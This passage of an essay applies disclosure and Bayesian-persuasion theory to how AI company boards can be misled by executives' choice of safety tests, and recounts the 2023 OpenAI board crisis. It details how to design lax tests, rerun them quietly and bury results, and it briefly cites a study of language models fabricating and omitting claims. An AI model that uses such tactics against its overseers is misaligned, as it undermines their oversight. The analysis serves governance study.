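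The solution is *x* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). If results exist 75% of the time, executives hide the worst third of them. Even if results exist 99% of the time, executives hide the worst 9%. The board does limited damage in that case because it responds to silence with a release level of only 0.09.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives the same relationship in a more general model: silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed. At an AI company, management may well be silent because it does not know about a problem. According to Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not at first realize that its own models were involved, so a director who heard nothing at that point would have been wrong to infer that management was hiding their involvement.

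A board that receives no bad news may therefore learn more by asking which tests the company started, and when, than by asking whether anything went wrong. The answer doesn't include any results, but it can raise *q* enough to make silence suspicious. The board must be able to check the answer, perhaps against records of computer use, because an executive who would hide a bad result might also deny having run the test.

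### Choosing not to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a manager is informed, but executives can choose whether to find out. An executive who never runs a test can truthfully say there are no results to report. Executives can also choose a test that suits their case, which raises separate problems.

A duty to disclose every result can make things worse. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied a seller who can test a product without buyers knowing. Suppose, in the game with degrees of release, that the test is free and the executive wants the highest release level possible. An executive whom the board believes to be uninformed gets 0.5. Without a duty to disclose, the executive can test in secret, show any result above 0.5 and otherwise claim not to have tested. This gives an average of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625, which is more than 0.5, so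 every executive tests. The board realizes this and stops believing anyone who claims to have no results, and unravelling follows.

Once executives have a duty to disclose their test results, one who tests gets an average of 0.5, the same as one who doesn't, so any small expense or inconvenience is enough to deter testing. If the board trusts executives to obey the rule, it also has to believe one who claims to have no results. The board therefore learns less than it did without the duty.

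In the yes-or-no example, executives gain from believable test results on a high-risk model but lose from them on a routine one. If they must disclose results, they test only the high-risk model, so the board gets results only on models it was already worried about, not on those it was inclined to trust.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) added a cost of investigating that varies in ways buyers cannot observe. Some sellers then stay ignorant because investigating is too expensive, so even without a duty to disclose, buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is ignorant or hiding bad news. Shavell's analysis is more favorable to the duty, because sellers who may hide bad results can have too strong an incentive to investigate. This conclusion probably does not apply to AI safety, where much of the harm would fall on people outside the company and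 executives may have too weak an incentive to investigate. A rule that requires companies to run tests as well as disclose the results would solve this problem. Safety frameworks can impose such a rule for the capabilities they name, but not for dangers that nobody thought to include.

People also avoid information for reasons unrelated to a board. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which studies whether language models look for safety evidence when they do not have to, reviews the research on humans. In experiments where one participant divides money with another, people used uncertainty about the consequences as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Economists call this "moral wiggle room". Not knowing can also protect people's self-image. An executive might put off an unwelcome test for similar reasons, without planning to deceive anyone.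 The executive could then sincerely tell the board that there is no evidence of danger, so the directors would need to ask whether anyone had looked for it.

### Evidence that is costly to show or arrives late

Some safety evidence is risky or time-consuming to show. A log of how a model breaks into software would help attackers, so a company has good reason to limit who sees it. Explaining a result can also take longer than directors have. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would take four years of medical training to explain to a patient.

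The effect of a cost to provide evidence depends on what the board would do without that evidence. For a safe high-risk model, the executive will accept any cost below 1, because the release depends on the evidence. For a routine model that the board will approve anyway, even the smallest cost is a reason to withhold it.

Timing can have the same effect as having no evidence. If the executive tells the board that the tests are still running, the table above applies, with *q* as the probability that the results would be ready by the meeting. Management can bring this about without lying by starting an eight-week test six weeks before the launch date.

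The board can wait for a conclusive result instead of approving the routine model now. Approving now gives it an average payoff of 0.5 and waiting gives it 0.9, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay lowers its payoff by less than 0.4. The executive does better when the board approves the routine model unchecked, so they will object even if the delay itself does no harm. Directors who are told there is no time to wait could ask who set the schedule.

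Managers have another reason to hold back when news arrives in stages. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) model a manager who receives information over time and must consider what else may turn up when deciding whether to disclose one piece. An executive with a worrying result might wait, hoping to present it with a fix. This can be reasonable, since a half-understood finding can mislead a board, but the company keeps making commitments to customers in the meantime. By the time the directors hear, stopping may cost far more than it would have at first. In the extreme case, they hear only after the launch, as a former OpenAI director has said happened with ChatGPT in 2022.

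### Whether people are suspicious enough of silence

Even when everyone knows that evidence exists and can easily be shown, unravelling happens only if the receiver assumes the worst about whatever is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. The sender knew a secret number and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie. Senders did best when receivers guessed high, and receivers did best when they guessed correctly.

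Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their reported beliefs matched their guesses, which suggests they misjudged what silence meant. When participants got feedback after every round, play moved toward full disclosure.

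Boards get little feedback of this kind, so they are closer to the participants who had none. In the routine case with *q* at 80%, directors who drew no conclusion from silence would put the chance of danger at 10% when it was actually 36%. They would approve the models that came without test results and lose an average of 0.79 on each, which would cancel all they had gained from seeing results for the others.

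Real reports mix claims the board can check with claims it cannot. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this mixture with five language models, which played both sender and receiver in simulated hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. The receiver could verify only some of the claims, at a cost. When the researchers changed which claims could be verified, senders shifted among fabricating, exaggerating and leaving things out. Models that persuaded well were often poor at judging others' claims. If executives respond similarly, a board that starts checking test logs should expect fewer false statements about tests but more omissions, and more optimism about whatever it cannot check.

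### Burying a finding in a long report

Executives can also hand over everything and count on the directors to miss the important part. Milgrom considers a salesman whose buyer can take in only some of the available data. In equilibrium, the salesman presents the most favorable results, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a company runs 20 tests and the board's agenda has room for three. A model with only a one-in-five chance of passing each test still has a 79% chance of passing at least three. Three passes are therefore weak evidence, even if each is genuine, and a board that does not know about the other 17 tests will give those passes too much weight.

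Bad news can also be hidden in a long document. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) gives the example of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Enron disclosed some of its creative accounting in its official filings, but buried it in thousands of pages that few readers could follow. The paper's experiment tested whether people make honest reports needlessly complicated, and whether this misleads readers.

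In the main sessions, 294 participants played 30 rounds each, switching at random between sender and receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could split it into up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the total. As in the experiment on silence, senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones.

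When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of senders used at least 15 numbers, and most of them used all 20. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72% used five or fewer, and most used just one. The complicated reports misled receivers, who guessed 1.2 too high on average when the secret number was 1 and 0.9 too high when it was 2. At 9 and 10, they guessed about 0.4 too low.

Receivers knew that a long report was a bad sign. When Jin and colleagues asked them how senders behaved, their answers implied a guess of about 2.5 for a report of 15 or more numbers. The true average was 3.7, and receivers guessed 4.2. They seem to have relied too much on their own arithmetic. In a separate test with four such sums, 34% of participants got all four right, while 42% thought they had. The 2018 draft of *Complex Disclosure* attributes the mistakes to this overconfidence. The published version is more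 cautious and leaves open the possibility that receivers were naive about why senders chose complexity.

Feedback helped participants less with complicated reports than with silence. Although they learned the true number after every round, their tendency to guess too high after complicated reports shrank by only about half over 30 rounds. Directors may therefore learn from experience to notice missing results sooner than they learn to doubt their own reading of a difficult document.

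A long report does not prove concealment. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, conclude that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform. Safety results often need a lot of explanation, and a board that punished length would lose useful detail. Directors can also now have a language model search a file they have no time to read, which the participants in the experiment could not do. This helps them find results that are in the file, but not those that management left out.

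Directors can also ask to see the worst results. If management picks the three best results out of 20, the board knows only that the other 17 are no better. If the board instead asks for the three worst and can inspect the full set, it knows how bad the results get. An executive who left out a worse result would then be making a false statement, which the test logs could expose.

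## Choosing the test: how executives can persuade a rational board

Asking for a model's worst results helps a board only if the tests could have produced bad ones. Executives usually decide which tests to run, and that choice can sway a board even if they report every result truthfully. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much the choice of test can influence a rational decision-maker. In their game, the sender (here, the executive) publicly picks a test before anyone knows the result, and the receiver (here, the board) then sees the full result. The sender does not need to know the true state, such as whether the model is safe. The receiver knows that the sender chose the test to get a particular decision and takes that into account when interpreting the result.

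The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, so without an investigation the judge acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise that to 60% by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for this judge to convict.

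### The executive's best test

A conclusive test of the high-risk model, which has a 40% chance of being unsafe, would lead to a release 60% of the time. The executive can do better with a test that passes every safe model and also a share *f* of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.4*f* / (0.6 + 0.4*f*)

The share of passing models that are unsafe reaches the board's 20% approval line when *f* is 37.5%. Out of 100 high-risk models, 60 are safe and pass, 15 are unsafe and pass, and 25 are unsafe and fail. The board releases all 75 that pass. It gains 1 from each of the 60 safe models and loses 4 on each of the 15 unsafe ones, so its average gain is 0, the same as if it had released none.

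| What the board has to go on (high-risk model) | Board's average gain | Executive's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's word | 0 | 0 |
| A conclusive test log, which the board knows exists | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The result of a test the executive designed | 0 | 0.75 |

The directors in the last row know how the test works and how often it passes unsafe models, and they draw the right conclusion from a pass. But the executive has designed the test so that a pass only just justifies a release, so the board gains nothing from the test.

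Such a test can look fair. Suppose an unsafe model is dangerous in just one of eight areas, each equally likely, and the company tests five of them thoroughly enough to catch any danger there. The tests would still miss 37.5% of unsafe models, even though every statement in the resulting report could be true.

With the routine model, which the board approves anyway, the executive's best choice is still not to test at all.

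Kamenica and Gentzkow's general result covers both cases. Let *v*(*p*) be the executive's payoff when the board thinks the model is unsafe with probability *p*. Here that is 1 if *p* is at most 20%, and 0 otherwise. A test can move the board's estimate up or down, but the possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to the prior *p*₀. This is the only limit on what a test can do to a rational board's beliefs, so the most the executive can get is

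*V*(*p*₀) = the maximum of E[*v*(*p*)] over all tests, where E[*p*] = *p*₀

*V* is the concave envelope of *v*, the lowest curve that never bends upward and never falls below *v*. In the release example, it stays at 1 up to the 20% line, then slopes down to 0 at 100%, where danger is certain. At 40% it is 0.75, which is what the executive gets from the best test. At 10% it is already 1, so no test can improve on that.

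Under the executives' best test, the board is certain the model is unsafe when it refuses a release, and only just willing to approve when it allows one. A company whose tests fail only flagrantly dangerous models and clear all others by a small margin would fit this pattern, although the difficulty of designing tests could also produce it.

A more cautious board gets a stricter test. If the board's loss from an unsafe release were 9 instead of 4, its approval line would be 10%, and the executive's best test would pass only one unsafe model in six. If the loss were 2, the test would pass three in four. So directors who come to share management's relaxed view of the risk will also see weaker evidence about it. The board's average gain is still 0 in all these cases.

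### Where these choices arise in safety testing

Real executives and their staff make many small decisions about testing, often in good faith, that together determine how many unsafe models would pass, without anyone calculating a value for *f*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with a coding model in February 2026, describes quite a few of these decisions.

One decision is which capabilities to test. For cyberattacks, OpenAI used three benchmarks, covering security puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI acknowledges gaps in these benchmarks in the card. For example, the web benchmark does not cover flaws in operating systems, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder.

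The testers also have to decide how many attempts to give the model. On the security puzzles, OpenAI scored whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. On the web benchmark, where it wanted to measure consistency, it scored single attempts. A model that solves each problem one time in ten would score 10% with single attempts and 72% with 12. If a board paper gave only the score, directors couldn't tell which rule had produced it.

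A model sometimes refuses to answer a dangerous question that it could have answered. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which makes the model look more dangerous. This can have a large effect, since an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on one biology test.

Choosing a threshold involves similar judgment. The card compares models with the median expert on a virology test and with an 80th-percentile expert on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A model that scored between those two levels would look worrying if compared with the median expert but reassuring if compared with the 80th-percentile expert.

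Coverage can also shrink for mundane reasons. OpenAI ran only 34 of the web benchmark's 40 challenges because of technical problems, and the model scored 90% on those. Depending on the missing six, its score on the full set could have been from about 76% to 92%. Results also apply only to the version of the model the company tested, with the tools it had at the time. Comparing companies does not help much. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that they often test different things, and may use different tools and settings even on the same benchmark.

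Finally, someone has to draw a conclusion from the results. For earlier models, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the results and decided the models fell short of the company's "high" level for cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as "high" while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there. Both that choice and the way OpenAI counted refusals were cautious. Discretion over tests is therefore not evidence of manipulation, but a director who reads only the conclusion is relying on a long series of other people's decisions.

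### A dispute over the same model

The classification of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a public argument about which safeguards the model required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber capability, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a breach could lead to fines.

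OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

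The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out this autonomy because its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

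Proxy tests are a reasonable way to assess something nobody can measure directly. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's own decisions about what the framework's condition meant and which proxies would show whether the model met it. For a board, the timing matters most. Directors who had agreed on the condition's meaning and the proxies before the tests would have known how much weight to give a reassuring result. If they first saw the clarification together with the result, they would have had to trust management on both.

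### Whether executives can bind themselves to a test

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes commitment, which Lin and colleagues divide into three parts: the sender settles on a reporting rule in advance, describes it honestly to the receiver, and then follows it. An executive who sets the passing score after seeing the result violates the first part. Any model can pass that way, so a pass gives the board no information, and a board that realizes this will go back to refusing the high-risk model. The executive's average gain then falls from 0.75 to 0, so even a selfish executive has a reason to want to be bound by a rule set in advance.

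Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where the assumption is roughly true. The law can require disclosure, as in the United States, where prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favors the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the rest. Registration can also work, as when major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that their conclusion still holds if the sender can conceal a result, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran and the sender cannot fake the outcome. The receiver then infers bad news from silence, as in the unravelling argument.

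SB 53 supplies some of this commitment for AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify their claims. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described it more critically to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Holding a company to its own plan makes its reports more believable. On its own, though, it also brings the company closer to the third row of the table above, where the executive gets 0.75 and the board gets 0. Changing that would require verifying the choice of tests as well as the truth of the results.

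### Quiet reruns

Executives might also run a test several times and show the board only the best result. Suppose an unsafe model has an independent 37.5% chance of passing the executive's best test on each run. After three runs, its chance of passing at least once is 76%. A board that saw one pass and assumed the test had been run only once would believe the risk was 20% when it was really 34%, and would lose an average of 0.61 per high-risk model.

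A board that expects reruns would refuse instead, but the executive can get around this by making each test stricter. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender who runs tests in private and discloses only the favorable results to a receiver who doesn't know how many tests the sender was able to run. Under fairly general conditions, the sender can still get the full persuasion payoff with stricter tests. For example, suppose the board knows that the executive will run a test three times. If each run passes 14.5% of unsafe models, 37.5% of them will pass at least once. So a strict test that management can repeat in private may be no better for the board than a lax test run once.

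Additional tests hurt the executive's credibility more when the board has an intermediate option. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who commits to one public test but may then run others quietly. If the public test gives a middling result, enough for a limited release but not a full one, the executive could run a conclusive second test, reveal the result if it shows the model is safe, and otherwise hide it and accept the limited release. The board will suspect this and become less willing to grant even the limited release. If the board is uncertain enough about how many tests the executive can run, the executive can't get the full persuasion payoff.

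This problem does not arise in the yes-or-no example, because a pass already gets the executive everything they want and a fail is conclusive. It also does not arise if the board knows exactly how many extra tests were possible, because the executive can then show all of them and prove that nothing is missing. A complete register of test runs would therefore help an honest executive as well as the board. But registers need enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 drug trials met a legal deadline for reporting their results.

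### An experiment on commitment

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) studies what happens when a sender's plan holds only some of the time. The same applies when a board suspects that management may override a test. If the chance of an override is 20%, the executive can compensate by choosing an official test that passes only 22% of unsafe models, so that the total share let through is still 37.5%. If the chance is above 37.5%, no test of this kind can persuade the board, because overrides alone would let too many unsafe models through.

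Their experiment used 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender publicly chose how likely each message would be for each color. The message came from this plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%. Otherwise, it came from a revised plan that the sender made privately after seeing the ball. Senders could lie about the color in half of the sessions and could only withhold it in the other half.

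The figures in the table come from the working paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), and measure how closely a perfectly rational receiver's guesses would have tracked the true color, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| | Plan holds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can only withhold: predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
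| Sender can lie: predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, a binding plan made senders' messages more informative when they could lie, but less informative when they could only withhold information. In the second case, senders committed to hiding some of the good news, which made silence look less suspicious. A board that already receives hard evidence could therefore learn less if it lets executives commit to a reporting rule they design themselves.

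The senders who could lie also showed why a plan has to bind. When the plan held 80% of the time, their announced plans scored 0.43, but the revisions they made after seeing the ball scored 0.02. Receivers seem to have understood this, since they paid much more attention to the announced plan when it was certain to hold than when it held only 20% of the time.

Under full commitment, messages were more than twice as informative when lying was banned, although in theory the ban should have made no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders behaved as if they could not commit, so they revealed everything when they could not lie and almost nothing when they could. This is mildly encouraging for boards, since it suggests that people do not exploit test design as fully as they could in theory. It also suggests that making test records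 hard to falsify is worthwhile even where, in theory, it is redundant.

### What the board can do in reply

A board can ask management to register each test before running it, specifying the version of the model, the number of attempts, the passing score and the meaning of any disputed term. This prevents management from quietly rerunning a test or changing the passing score, but it does not stop the executive from registering a test that passes 37.5% of unsafe models, so the board also needs some influence over the test's design.

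Lin and colleagues compare persuasion to an ultimatum, in which the executive proposes a test and the board can only accept or ignore it. With the high-risk model, the board gets 0 if it ignores the test and no more than 0 from the executive's best test. Much of the executive's advantage therefore comes from proposing first. If the board first said it would release the model only after a conclusive test, the executive would agree, because averaging 0.6 is better than getting 0.

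Directors may not know enough to specify a conclusive test. They could instead announce an approval threshold stricter than their 20% break-even point and let management design a test that meets it. The table shows the executive's best response.

| Board releases only if the chance of "unsafe" is at most | Unsafe models that pass | Releases | Board's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | 75% | 0 |
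| 10% | 16.7% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 7.9% | 63% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |

If the board lowers the highest chance of danger it will accept from 20% to 10%, it gets more than half the benefit of perfect information, and the executive loses only about one release in nine. But the board has to stick to the lower limit. If a test leaves a 15% chance of danger, releasing the model is still worth 0.25 to the board on average, so directors will be tempted to make an exception. An executive who expects them to give in will offer a weaker test from the start.

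The board can also run its own test, using its staff or an auditor it chooses. Suppose this test passes every safe model and catches half of the unsafe ones that management's test missed. If management can no longer change its test, the number of unsafe releases falls from 15 to 7.5 in every 100 high-risk models, and the board's average gain rises from 0 to 0.30. But if management knows about the board's test in advance, it can loosen its own until 75% of unsafe models pass. The board then catches half of those, 15 unsafe models are still released, and its gain returns to 0. If management can predict the strength of the board's test, the test helps the board only if it catches more than 62.5% of unsafe models. At that threshold, management's test already passes every unsafe model, so management can't loosen it further to offset a stronger board test.

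This is a reason for directors to let management commit to its tests first, and to keep the details of their own tests private until then. Directors can also test what management left out. In the example with eight areas of danger, a board that knows which five the company has tested can put all its effort into the other three. If it tests those thoroughly, it gets the full 0.6.

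## The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 as a test of the theory

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Altman, because they no longer believed what he told them, but he returned within days. Most of the people involved gave sworn testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in the spring of 2026, which makes this the best-documented case to compare with the theory.

Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Musk's AI company competes with OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, have each since founded an AI company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever also had a reason to protect OpenAI. In his October 2025 testimony,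 recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he still had a financial interest in the company and said he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

### What the board heard in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board first. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board in 2021, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, however, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern".

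Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, gave a more innocent account in *The Economist* in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Managers who expected a small demonstration might not have thought the board needed to know. But this let managers decide what was too small to mention, and because the directors didn't know about those decisions, they couldn't question them.

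That winter, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account in its summary of work by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman had not told the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes court testimony about the test from Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team. Campbell said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before it was evaluated by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, a group of internal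 reviewers separate from the board of directors. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set a strong precedent for more powerful ones. The two accounts differ on whether Microsoft bypassed the joint committee or OpenAI's own reviewers.

The directors also discovered that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner says Altman had not disclosed this while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary that strongly supports the dismissal, reports that Altman denied benefiting from the fund and said his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. Altman gave up control of the fund in 2024.

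Who owned the fund was relevant to how much the directors should discount Altman's reports, even though it had no bearing on whether a model was safe.

### Murati checks a claim about the lawyers

A later dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. It was separate from the India test, though some coverage of the trial confuses the two. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) describes Murati's testimony that Altman had falsely told her, rather than the board, that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Murati then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

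Peters does not name the model, but a lawyer in the deposition transcript calls the same dispute "the Turbo matter". According to the Piedmont Exedra's courtroom report, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman then released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's testimony contradicts this. Sutskever, who had written about the dispute for the directors, did not know whether the review had taken place.

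Murati was able to check Altman's claim without technical knowledge because he had attributed it to someone she could ask. Her check did not establish why his account differed from Kwon's, and he may have misunderstood Kwon. The main evidence that he deliberately said something false comes from Murati, who answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

### Sutskever's memo

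By the fall of 2023, the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worked for the company. The three independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. According to Mowshowitz, the board had once had nine members, but three allies of Altman had left without being replaced. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

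In October, Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Hagey's account, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley had not said this. McCauley gave similar testimony at the trial. Sutskever also objected to the paper, calling it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point supported Toner's removal.

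Sutskever shared concerns about Altman with the independent directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for screenshots. The resulting 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he did not send Altman a copy because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

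Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to several other people whose experiences the memo described. Doing so "didn't occur to me", he testified. The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had talked to them. In hindsight, he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

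A screenshot is fairly hard evidence that somebody wrote a message, but Murati and Sutskever chose which messages the directors saw, and Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed. The directors were therefore relying on a second biased sender and had the same problem as a board that sees only a model's three best test results.

The number of statements from which such a selection is drawn matters a great deal. Suppose a careful executive gets 5% of statements about approvals wrong, an unreliable one gets half wrong, and directors start out 90% confident that theirs is careful. One false statement should lower that confidence to 47%, and a second to 8%. But if those two were the only false statements among 20, the directors should be almost certain that the executive is careful.

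This arithmetic treats all statements as equally important, so it would miss an executive who misreports only when a lot depends on it. But it shows why Toner's document request produced stronger evidence than a collection of complaints. Toner checked all three claimed approvals, not just those already known to be false. With two of the three wrong, the directors' confidence would fall from 90% to 15%. If a single misunderstanding had caused both errors, it would fall only to about 63%, which may be why one discovery did not settle the matter. Toner has said that Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

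### The dismissal and the return

On November 16, 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

The company's managers turned against the decision almost at once. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and that Murati's was the first signature. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026)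 reports that Sutskever also signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Over the same weekend, the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he opposed the merger and recalled that practical obstacles on Anthropic's side ended the talks. Within days, the directors gave in and Altman returned. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

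Accounts differ on how much the directors told Murati about why they had dismissed Altman. Mowshowitz, following Hagey, says they did not give her their reasons when they asked her to take over. But in a text message early on the Monday, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Both accounts may be true if the directors explained themselves later in the weekend. Murati testified that the board had not been transparent and had not followed a process that people could trust.

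### OpenAI's reply, the review and the verdict

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. In their view, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require removal. They also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

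When Toner repeated the allegations in May 2024, OpenAI said it was disappointed. Meyer reported that OpenAI pointed to the review's conclusion that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the speed of the company's work or its finances. In *The Economist*, Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming during months of almost daily contact. Zilis was less satisfied with the review and testified that she was concerned OpenAI had not told the public what really happened.

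The two sides disagree less about the reason for the dismissal than they appear to. Toner had already told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the reason was a lack of trust rather than AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. But the board lost trust partly because of what Altman told it about safety procedures. Toner says that he gave the board inaccurate information about them "on multiple occasions", so it could not know how well they were working. A board can lose its ability to oversee safety this way without believing that any particular model is dangerous.

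The verdict in Musk's lawsuit neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about Altman's candor, which was only background to Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk vowed to appeal.

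### How the episodes fit the theory

The table classifies each episode based on how witnesses and reporters describe it. The labels describe what the listener could learn and do not imply that anyone intended to deceive.

| Episode | What the listener heard | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | The board heard nothing until after the release | Delay |
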